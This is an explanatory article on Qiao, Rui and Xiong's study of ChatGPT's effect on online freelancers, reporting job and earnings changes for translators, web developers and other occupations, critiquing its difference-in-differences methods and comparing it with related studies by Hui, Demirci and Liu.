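# Qiao, Rui and Xiong on how ChatGPT changed freelance work

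## What did Qiao, Rui and Xiong study, and how?

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, studied how the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 affected people who sell their work through an online freelance platform. They found that translators lost jobs and income while web developers gained both. In their August 2024 revision, they estimated that the number of jobs fell by about 9% for translators and rose by about 6% for web developers. They explain the difference with a model in which every occupation has an inflection point, a level of AI ability beyond which further improvement reduces a worker's jobs and profit.

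### Why freelancers?

An online labour market is a website where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. The paper also uses the term for a single occupation on such a site, so translation and web development count as two markets. On the platform in this study, a client posts a job at a fixed price or an hourly rate, freelancers send proposals, and the client picks one. The client pays and leaves a rating at the end.

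Demand for freelance work can fall without anyone losing a post. A client who has started translating product descriptions with ChatGPT doesn't advertise the next translation job. An employer with a translator on the payroll moves more slowly, partly because dismissal is costly and partly because the translator also does work that ChatGPT can't. As a result, early use of AI might not appear in conventional employment statistics, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. Qiao and colleagues also expected any large advance in AI to affect freelancers first. The platform also gave them a job-by-job history for each freelancer, with dates, prices and ratings, which payroll data rarely provides.

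Qiao, Rui and Xiong borrow two terms from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The displacement effect is the loss of human work because clients use AI instead. The productivity effect is the gain to workers because AI lets them do the same work at lower cost. Both can affect the same person in the same month. For example, a translator might lose half her clients to ChatGPT and finish the remaining work in half the time. Work records show only the net effect, so when the authors report a productivity effect for web developers, they mean that it outweighed displacement. Some clients may still have stopped hiring.

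### The versions of the paper

Dandan Qiao works at the National University of Singapore, Huaxia Rui at the University of Rochester and Qian Xiong at Tsinghua University. They posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv in December 2023. Rui (2023) described it for general readers the same month in *AI and Jobs*, a post on his business school's blog. Besides translators and web developers, the first version covered writers, machine learning specialists and physical scientists, with twelve months of data for each worker in those three groups. The August 2024 revision has sixteen months of data and eleven additional occupations.

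Two conference papers share another title. The authors presented *AI and Freelancers* (2024) at the International Conference on Information Systems (ICIS), and *AI and Freelancers* (2025) appeared in the proceedings of the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences (HICSS) on 7 January 2025. The Hawaii paper came out after the August 2024 revision, but its content is probably older, since it starts from the same numbers of workers as the first version. Its main estimates for translators and web developers are identical to those in the revision, but some others differ. For example, photographers' jobs rise by 36% in the Hawaii paper and by 24% in the revision.

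Qiao, Rui and Xiong revised the arXiv paper again in December 2025. The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Management Information Systems*, volume 43, number 1, pages 5 to 37. Its abstract reports the same opposite results for translators and web developers, but gives no figures. In *Editorial Introduction*, the journal's editor, Zwass (2026), calls the approach "innovative in its granularity", meaning that it examines separate labour markets one by one. He expects broader studies to build on it.

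### The workers and the months

Qiao, Rui and Xiong don't name the platform. They chose translation because ChatGPT already competed with tools such as Google Translate and DeepL. They chose web development because AI seemed able to help with the work but not to finish it. In one earlier experiment, programmers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot built a simple web server 55.8% faster than programmers without it, but a complete website also takes planning, design and debugging across several systems. Rui says the team predicted the direction of the effect in each field before running the test. Their comparison group was freelancers in construction design, whom ChatGPT should have affected little.

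The platform's search tool lists freelancers by specialty, up to a maximum number of results. Qiao, Rui and Xiong report collecting the records of 7,181 translators, 13,230 web developers and 6,293 construction designers in the August 2024 text, and 7,582, 15,000 and 6,743 in the Hawaii text. Translation and web development have more freelancers than the tool returns, so the records for those two fields are samples, and Qiao, Rui and Xiong don't explain in either text how the platform decides whom to list. Freelancers who deleted their profiles before the search would presumably be missing, which matters most for translation, where people had the most reason to leave.

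Qiao, Rui and Xiong next removed everyone who had not accepted a job before 1 November 2022. Dividing the monthly records in the August 2024 text by sixteen months gives 5,734 translators, 10,778 web developers and 5,418 construction designers, or 21,930 people in total. The same calculation for the Hawaii text gives 21,922, so the different starting counts hardly matter. The rule about earlier jobs matters more because it restricts the study to people who were already working on the platform. A web developer who signed up in 2023, for example, is not in the data. If the market for websites grew and newcomers took part of the growth, these records would not show that part.

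The study compares the six months from May to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with the ten months from January to October 2023, after it. Qiao, Rui and Xiong left out November and December 2022 to avoid the holidays and any effects of activity just before the release. The months from January to April therefore appear only in the later period.

### Three measures of work

All three outcomes cover only focal jobs, meaning jobs in the freelancer's main occupation. If a translator also takes on data entry, for example, Qiao, Rui and Xiong exclude those jobs. In the August 2024 version, focal jobs make up 64.5% of all jobs accepted by translators, 80.2% of those accepted by web developers and 66.4% of those accepted by construction designers.

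The first outcome is the number of focal jobs a worker accepts in a month. The second is the focal share, which is that number divided by the number of all jobs the worker accepts that month. The third is earnings, the total pay from those focal jobs. Qiao, Rui and Xiong date everything by acceptance, so the whole fee for a website that takes half a year counts in the month when the developer took the job.

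Qiao, Rui and Xiong record the focal share as zero in any month when a freelancer has no focal job, including months with no work at all. Translators' average share is only 0.169, although 64.5% of the jobs they accept are focal. The measure therefore mostly tracks whether a translator found any translation work that month, and a fall in it is weak evidence that translators moved into other kinds of work.

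Qiao, Rui and Xiong take logarithms of the number of jobs and of earnings, so their estimates are in log points. For small changes, 0.01 log points is about 1%. Most of the monthly records are zeros, which have no logarithm. Translators accepted a focal job in only 19% of their monthly records, and web developers in about 21%. The regressions keep the empty months, so the researchers must have added a constant, most likely 1, before taking logarithms.

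This affects how literally one can take the percentages. With a constant of 1, a freelancer who goes from earning nothing in a month to earning 300 moves by 5.7 log points. If that happened in just six of every hundred monthly records, the average would rise by about a third of a log point, which the paper's formula converts into a 40% gain, whatever happened to people who had work all along. For job counts, the formula can understate the change. Going from one job to two is a 100% increase, but the formula gives 50%. The signs of the estimates don't have this problem, but the percentages, especially those for earnings, are only a rough guide to size.

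### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that 100 translators accept 50 jobs a month before ChatGPT and 40 after it, while 100 construction designers go from 30 to 27. Some of the translators' 10 lost jobs might have gone anyway, for example because clients everywhere were cutting their budgets. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the designers' loss of 3, on the assumption that the translators would also have lost 3 without ChatGPT, which leaves a loss of 7. With logarithms, the estimate compares proportions instead. The translators kept 80% of their jobs and the designers 90%, and 80 divided by 90 is 0.89, so the estimated loss is about 11%.

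The authors do the same for thousands of monthly records at once, with this regression:

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,ChatGPT_{it} + \beta_2 X_{it} + \eta_i + \tau_t + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is one of the three outcomes for worker $i$ in month $t$, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The variable $ChatGPT_{it}$ equals 1 for a worker in the affected occupation in any month after the release, and 0 otherwise. It therefore equals 1 for every translator from January 2023 on, whether or not that translator or any client ever used ChatGPT. Its coefficient, $\beta_1$, is the difference-in-differences estimate that the regression is meant to produce.

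The worker effect $\eta_i$ gives each freelancer a separate baseline. It absorbs whatever stays fixed about a person over the sixteen months, such as native language or long-standing skill, so the estimate comes from changes within each person's record. The month effect $\tau_t$ absorbs whatever moves both occupations together in a given month, such as a platform-wide slump, but not seasonal changes that affect only one of them. If construction design has a slow start to the year and translation doesn't, part of that difference ends up in $\beta_1$, because the data don't include an earlier January to April for comparison.

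$X_{it}$ is tenure, the number of months since the worker registered. As a plain count of months, it adds almost nothing to the model, because everyone's tenure goes up by one each month and the worker and month effects already account for that. The last term, $\epsilon_{it}$, is the variation the other terms don't explain. Qiao, Rui and Xiong cluster their standard errors by worker to allow for correlation between the same worker's observations in different months.

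The results depend on the assumption that the two occupations would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. No test can establish that for 2023, but Qiao, Rui and Xiong checked whether a gap had opened between May and October 2022 and found no statistically significant one.

### Matching

Before ChatGPT's release, web developers' jobs paid much more than construction designers' jobs, and translators' jobs paid less. Qiao, Rui and Xiong therefore used propensity score matching to compare only workers with similar records. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a worker belongs to the affected occupation, given that worker's characteristics. They based it on experience, number of focal jobs accepted, average job price, average hourly rate and average rating, all measured before the release. They matched each translator to the construction designer with the closest score and discarded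 translators who had no designer close enough. They did the same for web developers.

In the August 2024 text this left 2,276 workers in the translation analysis and 3,139 in the web development analysis, counting the construction designers in each. That is about one in five of the people available. (The second total is odd, so the two sides can't be equal in size. Perhaps some designers served as the match for more than one developer.)

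The matching worked well on the characteristics they used. For job prices, the standardised difference (the size of the gap between two group averages, divided by the spread of the data) fell from 0.46 to 0.01 between translators and designers, and from 0.65 to 0.01 between web developers and designers.

The matched workers are no longer typical. The web developers who resemble construction designers have cheaper projects, with a typical job price about 40% below that of web developers before matching. They are also well established, as are the matched translators, who typically had about twenty focal jobs behind them. The 6% gain in jobs for web developers therefore applies to experienced freelancers with fairly small projects, and might not hold for beginners or developers with the largest contracts. In the Hawaii text, Qiao and colleagues also tried weighting workers based on their propensity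 scores, which keeps far more of them in the sample. The estimates kept their signs but shrank.

### Why construction design?

Qiao, Rui and Xiong give three reasons for this comparison group in the August 2024 text. In a 2023 study of which jobs language models could affect, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had ranked construction among the least exposed industries. Researchers in architecture and engineering had described their field as slow to digitise because it consists of many separate firms and relies on specialised skills. Attempts to build ChatGPT into design programs such as 3D Max and Revit were still at the concept stage and far from handling a project independently.

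The Hawaii text adds two measurements. The authors matched each of the three markets to its nearest equivalents in Edward Felten and colleagues' index of how exposed occupations are to AI, and averaged the scores. They also tracked how often people searched Google for ChatGPT together with the name of each market. Construction design scored lowest on both.

All five reasons support the claim that ChatGPT mostly didn't affect construction designers. But difference-in-differences also requires that, without ChatGPT, work in translation and web development would have followed the same trend as construction design, and low exposure to AI doesn't show this. For instance, a fall in building activity in 2023 would make web developers appear to gain from ChatGPT even if it hadn't helped them.

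## What happened to translators, web developers and other freelancers?

Between January and October 2023, translators accepted 9.0% fewer focal jobs than the comparison with construction designers would predict, and earned 29.7% less from them. Web developers accepted 6.4% more and earned 66.5% more. The focal share fell by 0.057 for translators and rose by 0.064 for web developers. Each of these six estimates is more than four times its standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the changes is less certain, as is whether ChatGPT caused all of them.

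### The pattern month by month

Qiao, Rui and Xiong also estimated the gap between each occupation and construction design for each month, measured against October 2022. In the Hawaii paper, translators' jobs were already down by 0.077 log points in January 2023. The loss reached 0.110 in April and 0.134 in September. Qiao and colleagues suggest that clients needed time to find out whether ChatGPT could replace a translator.

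Web developers' jobs were 0.070 log points above the baseline in January and stayed between 0.044 and 0.084 above it through October. Qiao, Rui and Xiong attribute the rise to developers being able to use ChatGPT at once. That is possible, but developers would have had to learn the tool, speed up their work and turn the extra speed into more contracts within about a month of the release. An unrelated change around the turn of the year would produce the same sudden, lasting rise.

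January to April appear only in the later period, which could bias the main estimates. Comparing the average of the monthly estimates for May to October in each year avoids this problem. It gives a gain of about 0.06 log points for web developers and a loss of about 0.10 for translators. Both are close to the main estimates, so a slow start to the year in construction design can't explain the results.

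### Smaller estimates from other methods

The authors repeated the analysis in three other ways. All the estimates kept their signs, and all of them shrank.

| Method | Translators' jobs | Translators' earnings | Web developers' jobs | Web developers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (main estimates) | −0.094 | −0.353 | +0.062 | +0.510 |
| Matching with market trends | −0.064 | −0.277 | +0.042 | +0.382 |
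| Synthetic control | −0.055 | −0.168 | +0.038 | +0.208 |
| Weighting | −0.041 | −0.123 | +0.035 | +0.283 |

*All figures are in log points.*

The regression with market trends gives each occupation its own straight-line trend and attributes only departures from that trend to ChatGPT. The synthetic control method builds a comparison group from a weighted mix of construction designers whose earlier record tracks that of the translators or web developers. Weighting raises the number of people in the analysis from 2,276 to 5,803 for translation and from 3,139 to 10,155 for web development, and it gives more weight to people who resemble the other group.

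The headline figures are therefore the highest estimates. On the same scale, the other methods give a job loss of 4% to 6% for translators and a gain of about 4% for web developers. Estimates for web developers' earnings range from 23% to 67%. The weighted estimates probably best describe an ordinary freelancer on the platform, because matching leaves out so many people.

### Eleven more occupations

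The platform sorts freelancers into twelve broad categories. For the August 2024 revision, Qiao, Rui and Xiong left out the category that contains construction design and picked one occupation from each of the other eleven, so photography represents all design and creative work. Each occupation had to have at least about 1,000 workers but be small enough for the search tool to return all of them.

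| Occupation | Jobs per worker (August 2024) | Jobs per worker (Hawaii) | Earnings per worker (August 2024) | Filled jobs in the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and business writing | −0.079 | −0.079 | −0.390 | −0.276 |
| Language tutoring and interpretation | −0.071 | – | −0.159 | −0.196 |
| Information security and compliance | +0.055 | +0.055 | +0.292 | +0.197 |
| Financial planning | +0.074 | +0.098 | +0.425 | +0.155 |
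| Game design and development | +0.091 | – | +0.563 | +0.158 |
| Community management and tagging | +0.092 | +0.094 | +0.673 | +0.133 |
| Project management | +0.100 | +0.126 | +0.694 | +0.257 |
| Corporate and contract law | +0.122 | +0.122 | +0.515 | +0.156 |
| Data mining and management | +0.153 | +0.153 | +0.895 | +0.206 |
| Marketing, PR and brand strategy | +0.191 | +0.258 | +1.251 | +0.057 |
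| Photography | +0.214 | +0.311 | +1.018 | +0.251 |

*All figures are in log points. A dash means that the Hawaii paper does not cover the occupation.*

Writers and language tutors lost work, and the other nine occupations gained it. The evidence of a loss is weaker for tutors, because neither their earnings nor their focal share changed by a statistically significant amount. Photographers had the largest gain in jobs and marketers the largest gain in earnings, about 250% if the estimate is taken literally.

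Five of the nine occupations that appear in both versions have different estimates, and the larger estimate is always in the Hawaii paper. For photographers' jobs the difference is 0.097, more than the whole estimated effect on web developers. Both versions describe the same method, so Qiao and colleagues probably changed which workers or jobs they counted. The standard errors don't capture the uncertainty shown by these differences.

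The last column of the table comes from a separate analysis. For these eleven occupations, the authors had every freelancer's records, so they could count all the jobs that clients filled each week from January 2022 to October 2023. Filled writing jobs fell by 0.276 log points, or about 24%, relative to construction design. In every occupation, the market as a whole moved in the same direction as the individual workers, even though the weekly counts include people who joined the platform late and the worker-level analysis does not.

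No such count exists for translation or web development, where Qiao, Rui and Xiong had only samples of freelancers. An established web developer might have won more jobs because clients ordered more websites, or because clients moved their orders from beginners to people with good ratings, and the records can't separate these two explanations.

### Experience and location

Qiao, Rui and Xiong split the freelancers in each occupation by experience, at the median number of focal jobs accepted before ChatGPT's release. Translators below the median lost 0.044 log points of work, or about 4%. Those above it lost a further 0.102 log points, for a total of about 14%. Among web developers, experience made no detectable difference.

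Qiao, Rui and Xiong offer two explanations for what happened to the translators. ChatGPT may have made experience worth less, so that established translators lost the advantage that had brought them more clients. Or those translators may have anticipated trouble and started to leave. In the abstract of the journal version, the researchers favour the second explanation, writing that experienced translators "seem more likely to exit the market". But the job counts don't show whether translators chose to leave, because a translator who turns work down has the same record as one nobody hires.

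The log(1 + jobs) scale may also explain part of the difference. Suppose clients halve their orders from everyone. A translator who goes from two jobs a month to one falls by 0.41 on this scale, while one who goes from one job every ten months to one every twenty falls by only about 0.03 on average. Busy people therefore appear to lose far more, even when the proportional loss is the same. But the scale should also make experienced web developers appear to gain more, and they don't, so it may not be the main reason.

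Living in the United States made no difference to translators, but American web developers gained 0.096 log points more than developers elsewhere, or about 16% against 6%. Qiao, Rui and Xiong attribute this to better access to ChatGPT and more familiarity with it. They argue that a translator's location shouldn't matter, because translators lose work through their clients' choices. The American advantage is plausible but imprecisely estimated, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.19 log points.

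The headings for focal share and earnings appear to be swapped in the experience and location tables of both the August 2024 text and the Hawaii paper. As printed, the focal share of American web developers rises by 0.98, which would take a typical developer from almost no web work to only web work. With the headings exchanged, the figures are consistent with the main results, and American developers' extra gain is 0.493 log points in earnings and 0.072 in focal share. Both estimates are only weakly significant.

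### How much did earnings change?

Qiao, Rui and Xiong must have added a constant to earnings before taking logs to handle months without earnings, and this makes their earnings percentages depend on the currency unit. Chen and Roth (2022) proved in *Logs with zeros?* that if a treatment changes how many people have any earnings at all, changing the unit can make an estimate based on log(1 + earnings) any size.

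If a freelancer's monthly earnings rise from $300 to $600, the logarithm rises by about 0.69 whether the data are in dollars or cents. If they rise from nothing to $300, it rises by 5.7 in dollars and by 10.3 in cents. Switching to cents therefore gives much more weight to people who move between no work and some work. Chen and Roth show that multiplying the unit by *a* shifts the estimate by about log(*a*) times the change in the proportion of people with any earnings.

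The focal share, which mostly tracks whether someone found any focal work that month, gives a rough measure of that change. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the web developers' estimate in cents would be:

$$0.510 + 0.064 \times 4.6 \approx 0.80$$

The 66.5% gain becomes roughly 120%. For translators, −0.353 becomes about −0.62, so the loss grows from 29.7% to roughly 46%. These approximations are based on the published tables and assume that Qiao, Rui and Xiong used log(1 + earnings), with earnings in dollars. They still show that none of the four percentages measures how much more or less money people made.

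The problem is common in economics. Chen and Roth recalculated results from articles in the *American Economic Review* that used a similar transformation. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than its original size.

The tables suggest that the earnings estimates mostly reflect web developers having work in more months and translators in fewer. The average logarithm of the matched web developers' job prices was about 6.4 before the release, equivalent to a price of about $600. If an additional 6.4% of months went from no work to one job at that price, the average logarithm of earnings would rise by about 0.41, four-fifths of the estimated 0.510. The same calculation accounts for about nine-tenths of the translators' loss. The earnings results therefore provide little evidence about whether pay changed for people who were working anyway.

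The focal share may be the best measure of the size of the effect, since it doesn't depend on a currency. In the main estimates, translators had focal work in about 6 fewer months out of every 100, and web developers in about 6 more. With weighting, translators had about 2 fewer and web developers about 4 more. Translators had focal work in only about 19 of every 100 months over the whole period, so even a loss of 2 is noticeable, and a loss of 6 would be severe.

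The results for writers suggest how much the usual conversion can understate a change in job counts. The loss per writer converts to about 8%, compared with about 24% for the whole market. Some of the gap arises because the two analyses cover different people and months. But unlike the market total, the worker-level figure is also based on records that are mostly zeros.

One remedy Chen and Roth describe is Poisson regression, which can express the change in average earnings, including zeros, as a percentage of what the average would otherwise have been. That percentage is the same whether earnings are measured in dollars or in cents. Qiao, Rui and Xiong could run this regression on the records they already have.

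### Did construction design hold steady?

If construction design fell by 0.062 log points, or about 6%, for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, the web developers' gain would disappear and the translators' true loss would be about 14% instead of 9%.

The results for photographers are a reason to take this seriously. ChatGPT can't photograph a wedding, and in 2023 it could help a photographer with little beyond emails, captions and planning. Yet photographers' jobs rose more than three times as much as web developers' jobs. Qiao, Rui and Xiong point out that photography needs creativity and human contact, which could explain why photographers didn't lose work, but not why they gained so much. A fall in construction design would explain part of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because that would take a fall of 0.214 log points, which would turn the web developers' gain into a large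 loss. Photography may also have grown for reasons specific to that field. In either case, the method counts growth that ChatGPT probably didn't cause as an effect of ChatGPT, and it could have done the same for web development.

Demand for building design weakened around the time of ChatGPT's release, at least in the United States. The American Institute of Architects (AIA) surveys architecture firms every month and publishes a billings index, on which a score below 50 indicates falling billings. AIA's *Demand for design services decreases considerably* (2022) gives a score of 47.7 for October 2022, the first decline since January 2021, so billings held up for the first five of the study's six months before the release. According to AIA's *ABI December 2023*, billings then fell in eight months of 2023, and the year was particularly hard for firms that design apartment buildings. AIA (2023)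 reported 44.8 for September, the lowest score since December 2020, and AIA's *ABI October 2023* (2023) gives 44.3 for the study's final month. The U.S. Census Bureau (2024) estimated that builders also started 9.0% fewer homes in 2023 than in 2022.

These figures don't show that freelance designers lost work. Not all of the platform's clients are American, and a billings index measures how widespread a decline is, not how deep. Conditions at architecture firms were also mixed, as AIA reported that in December 2023 firms had an average of 6.7 months of work waiting and employed more people than a year earlier. Still, a 6% fall in freelance design jobs would not be unusual in such a year.

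AI may have taken work from the comparison group of construction designers. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied job posts on a large freelance platform after the arrival of the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. Posts for 3D modelling fell by 15.57% relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. Some construction designers presumably sell 3D images of buildings as well as plans. Qiao, Rui and Xiong justify choosing them by their low exposure to ChatGPT and other language models, which does not rule out exposure to image generators.

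Qiao, Rui and Xiong's main defence is that they found no significant gap between the occupations before ChatGPT's release. But with standard errors of about 0.02, their test could easily miss a gap of 0.04 log points in a single month, which is two-thirds of the web developers' gain. The estimate for web developers rose from −0.021 to +0.027 between June and August 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected it.

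A more serious limit is that the test covers only the months before the release, while the weakness in building design began in October 2022 and continued through 2023. Market trends don't solve this, because a straight line can't capture a sudden drop at the turn of the year. Synthetic control doesn't solve it either, because it compares the web developers with designers who resembled them in the past, and if building work then fell for all designers, it would fall for those designers too.

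The evidence for the translators' loss is stronger than the evidence for the web developers' gain. For the loss to be false, construction design would have had to grow by about 0.09 log points while translation stayed flat, and the American data point the other way. Something other than ChatGPT could still have hurt translators. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their study because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it. But a slow decline from such tools should have been visible before November 2022, and the monthly estimates show no sign of one.

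The difference between the two occupations is also fairly secure. A fall in construction design would raise both estimates by a similar amount, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the error, though some would remain because the authors matched translators and web developers to different designers. The estimate for web developers is higher than the one for translators by about 0.16 log points in the main results and 0.08 with weighting. If construction design shrank, some or all of that difference could come from translators losing work while web developers kept theirs.

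## Do Hui et al. and Demirci et al. find the same?

Qiao and colleagues, Demirci and colleagues, and Hui, Reshef and Zhou (*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, 2024) all found less work for writers after ChatGPT's release. The results for web developers conflict. Demirci and colleagues found 21% fewer posts for software, app and web development, whereas Qiao and colleagues found 6.4% more jobs per web developer. Hui and colleagues don't report a separate estimate for programmers.

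### Writers and designers on Upwork

Hui and colleagues followed about 80,000 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023, using profiles and work histories collected in the final month. The affected group offers writing, editing and proofreading, and the comparison group works in occupations that ChatGPT should have affected less. Everyone in the sample has a single occupation and has completed at least one job.

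After ChatGPT's release, writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. The chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points. Hui and colleagues describe this as about a tenth of the baseline, but freelancers in their sample worked in 18% of months on average, so it would be closer to a fifteenth.

The 2% figure probably understates the loss. Hui and colleagues transformed the job counts with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves much like log(1 + jobs) and has the same problem with months without work. A Poisson regression in their appendix avoids this problem and estimates that writers' jobs fell by about 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 24%.

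The evidence for a loss of earnings is weaker. Without the control variables, the estimated loss shrinks from 5.2% to 3.5% and is no longer statistically significant. Those controls include past income and the number of completed jobs, which ChatGPT could have changed.

The comparison group is very broad. This regression covers 195 of Upwork's 215 occupations, so most programmers must be in it, and translators may be too. If these people also lost work, the estimate for writers is too small, which is why Hui and colleagues call it a lower bound. If web developers gained work, the estimate could be too large.

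Hui and colleagues repeated the analysis for designers, image editors and artists, using April 2022 as the cutoff because OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 that month; Midjourney followed in July. Jobs fell by 2.1% and earnings by 5.2%, almost exactly as much as for writers. Because the date and the workers are different, a single disturbance on the platform at the end of 2022 can't explain both results. But the designers' loss of earnings also depends on the control variables, and the Poisson estimate for their jobs is too imprecise to be useful.

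Past success did not protect freelancers. Writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost 0.041 on the transformed scale, against 0.017 for writers without it. Losses were also larger among those with a high success rate or hourly rate. In their summary for Brookings, Hui and colleagues suggest that AI lets less experienced freelancers produce work nearly as good as that of the best, so clients see less reason to pay for a reputation.

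This only loosely resembles the finding that experienced translators lost more work than others. Qiao and colleagues measured experience by the number of earlier jobs, and on that measure Hui and colleagues found no detectable difference among writers. Also, if everyone lost the same proportion of their work, busy people would still lose more on both teams' scales. The results are good evidence that a strong record didn't protect people, but weaker evidence that it made their losses worse.

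### Job posts across a whole platform

Demirci and colleagues counted job posts instead of freelancers' jobs. They argue that a freelancer's record can change for many reasons other than demand, and that a study of existing profiles can have survivorship bias because it misses people who have left. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that they don't observe closed accounts.

Demirci and colleagues used about 1.4 million job posts from a large, unnamed freelance platform, dated July 2021 to July 2023. Clients label each post with skill tags, such as "Video Editing". An algorithm grouped tags that often appear together, and the researchers sorted these groups into types of work. They treated writing, engineering, and software, app and web development as prone to automation, and compared them with data entry, audio work and video work.

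Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone work fell by 21% relative to the comparison group. The fall was 30% for writing, 21% for software, app and web development, and 10% for engineering. Three other statistical methods give falls of 21% to 32% for writing and 15% to 17% for software. All of these estimates show a fall, but each estimate for a single type of work compares it with only three others, so the standard errors are unreliable.

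Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% in the year after the new image generators arrived. The fall was already about 13% when Demirci and colleagues used only data up to ChatGPT's release.

Demirci and colleagues left out translation, so their study can't confirm or contradict the translators' loss. The results for writing can be compared directly, and they are close. Qiao and colleagues found 24% fewer filled writing jobs in the whole market, using a different comparison group and probably a different platform.

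The remaining posts also changed. In their February 2024 draft, Demirci and colleagues looked at clients who posted both before and after the release. Relative to the comparison group, those posting automation-prone work received 8.57% more bids per post, offered maximum budgets that were 5.71% higher, and listed 0.51% more skill tags. The abstract of the published version keeps the falls of 21% and 17% and also reports more competition, greater complexity and higher pay, but gives no figures for these three changes. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, which describes a later version than the draft, has the same figures for bids and budgets but puts the rise in required skills at 2.18%. Even that would add only about a tenth of a tag to a post with five. The higher budgets may mean that clients paid more for the same work, or that they took their smallest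 jobs to ChatGPT and posted only the larger ones.

### Liu et al. on programming

Qiao and colleagues call *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) the closest work to theirs. Liu and colleagues used 1.6 million jobs posted between September 2021 and August 2023. In the latest version, they divide the platform into 1,082 small markets and compare those whose skills are closer to a language model's abilities with the rest. They report that posts fell by 22.1%, bids by 16.8% and the value of completed contracts by 31.5%, but they read log points directly as percentages. The usual conversion gives 20%, 15% and 27%. Demand for programming fell about as much as demand for other exposed work, but bids fell much less because existing freelancers moved into programming. This move came mostly from freelancers who were highly rated or had already earned money on the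 platform. In markets dominated by scripting languages, the kind used for many websites, Liu and colleagues found no significant decline relative to the comparison group. Demirci and colleagues combine websites with all other software, and their 21% may therefore not describe web development alone.

### Why do the results for web development differ?

The table compares the two studies that conflict with the study by Hui and colleagues.

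| | Qiao and colleagues | Hui and colleagues | Demirci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Not named | Upwork | Not named |
| Unit counted | Jobs accepted per freelancer per month | Jobs started per freelancer per month | Posts per week in each country |
| Type of pay | Fixed and hourly | Fixed and hourly | Fixed only |
| Affected group | Translators; web developers | Writers, editors and proofreaders | Writing; software, app and web development; engineering |
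| Comparison group | Construction designers | Less affected occupations | Data entry, audio and video work |
| Period | May–October 2022 and January–October 2023 | January 2022–April 2023 | July 2021–July 2023 |
| Main result | Translators −9.0%, web developers +6.4% | −2% | Writing −30%, software −21%, engineering −10% |

In log points, the estimates are +0.062 for web developers' jobs and −0.231 for software posts, a gap of 0.293.

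#### Comparison groups

Both estimates depend heavily on the comparison group. If construction design lost work while data entry, audio and video work stayed steady, the same web developers would appear to gain in one study and lose in the other.

Writing jobs give a rough measure of this difference. Filled writing jobs fell by 0.276 log points relative to construction design, and writing posts fell by 0.362 relative to data entry, audio and video work. If demand for writing fell equally in both places, construction design did worse than the other comparison group by about 0.09. Compared with that group, web developers would have a loss of about 0.02 instead of a gain of 0.062. Posts for 3D modelling, which fell by 0.169 log points, suggest a larger correction. If construction design fell as much, web developers would have lost about 10% of their jobs. That is probably too pessimistic, since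 part of the fall in 3D modelling came before ChatGPT.

The estimated loss in software posts also depends on the choice of comparison work. Software, app and web development made up 35.3% of the posts in Demirci et al.'s sample before ChatGPT and 33.7% after it. Data entry stayed at 8.6%, while video work grew from 2.9% to 3.9%. These shares imply that software posts fell by 13% relative to all the comparison work combined, but by only 5% relative to data entry. The main estimate is larger partly because it weights data entry, audio and video equally, although data entry had more than twice as many posts as the other two together. Switching from all the comparison work to data entry alone also reduces the fall in writing posts, from 29% to 22%, but it remains large.

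The comparison groups could therefore account for a large part of the gap, and perhaps for the difference in sign.

#### Posts and filled jobs

In Demirci and colleagues' data, clients hire someone for only about a quarter of posts. Suppose 100 posts lead to 25 jobs. If posts fall to 79 but clients fill 34% of them instead of 25%, jobs can still rise by 6.4%, to 26.6. This could happen if the clients who turned to ChatGPT were mostly ones who rarely hired anyone. But Liu and colleagues measured completed contracts as well as posts, and found no significant difference between programming and other exposed work in how much the value of completed contracts fell. So filled programming work seems to have shrunk too, at least on their platform.

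#### Fixed and hourly pay

Demirci et al.'s main analysis covers only fixed-price posts, about 80% of those available. Hourly work is especially common in web development. In Qiao et al.'s data, web developers had an hourly job in 57% of the months in which they accepted web work, compared with 27% for translators. If clients moved from fixed-price to hourly contracts, Demirci et al. would count a loss where Qiao et al. would not. But Demirci et al. also checked hourly jobs and report that their results hold, so this is unlikely to explain much of the difference between the two papers' findings.

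#### Platforms

The platform in Qiao et al. resembles Upwork, which also sorts freelancers into three levels of occupation. Demirci et al. and Liu et al. probably used a different platform. They report almost the same number of skill tags, 2,712 and 2,719, so they may well have both studied the same one. If so, their findings that programming posts fell are not independent.

If clients moved web projects in particular from one platform to the other, posts could fall on the first while jobs rose on the second. None of the studies follows clients across platforms, so this is possible but untested. A general decline on one platform wouldn't affect the results, because each study subtracts the change in its comparison group.

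#### Established freelancers and the whole market

The freelancers in Qiao et al.'s study were already established, so they could do better than the market by taking work from other freelancers. If total web jobs fell by 21% while theirs rose by 6.4%, their share of those jobs would have to grow by about a third, for example from 45% to 60%.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence of a gap in this direction. Contract value fell by 31.5% in the exposed markets, but by only 11.6% for freelancers who had earned money before ChatGPT and worked only in those markets. The two figures are different kinds of average, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that established freelancers can lose much less than the market as a whole. Neither figure shows an increase, though, and Qiao and colleagues found that more experienced web developers did no better than less experienced ones.

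Established freelancers could also gain in a shrinking market if their competitors leave faster than jobs disappear. Suppose 100 web developers share 40 jobs a month. If jobs fall by 20%, to 32, and the number of developers falls by 25%, to 75, jobs per remaining developer rise from 0.40 to 0.43, or about 7%.

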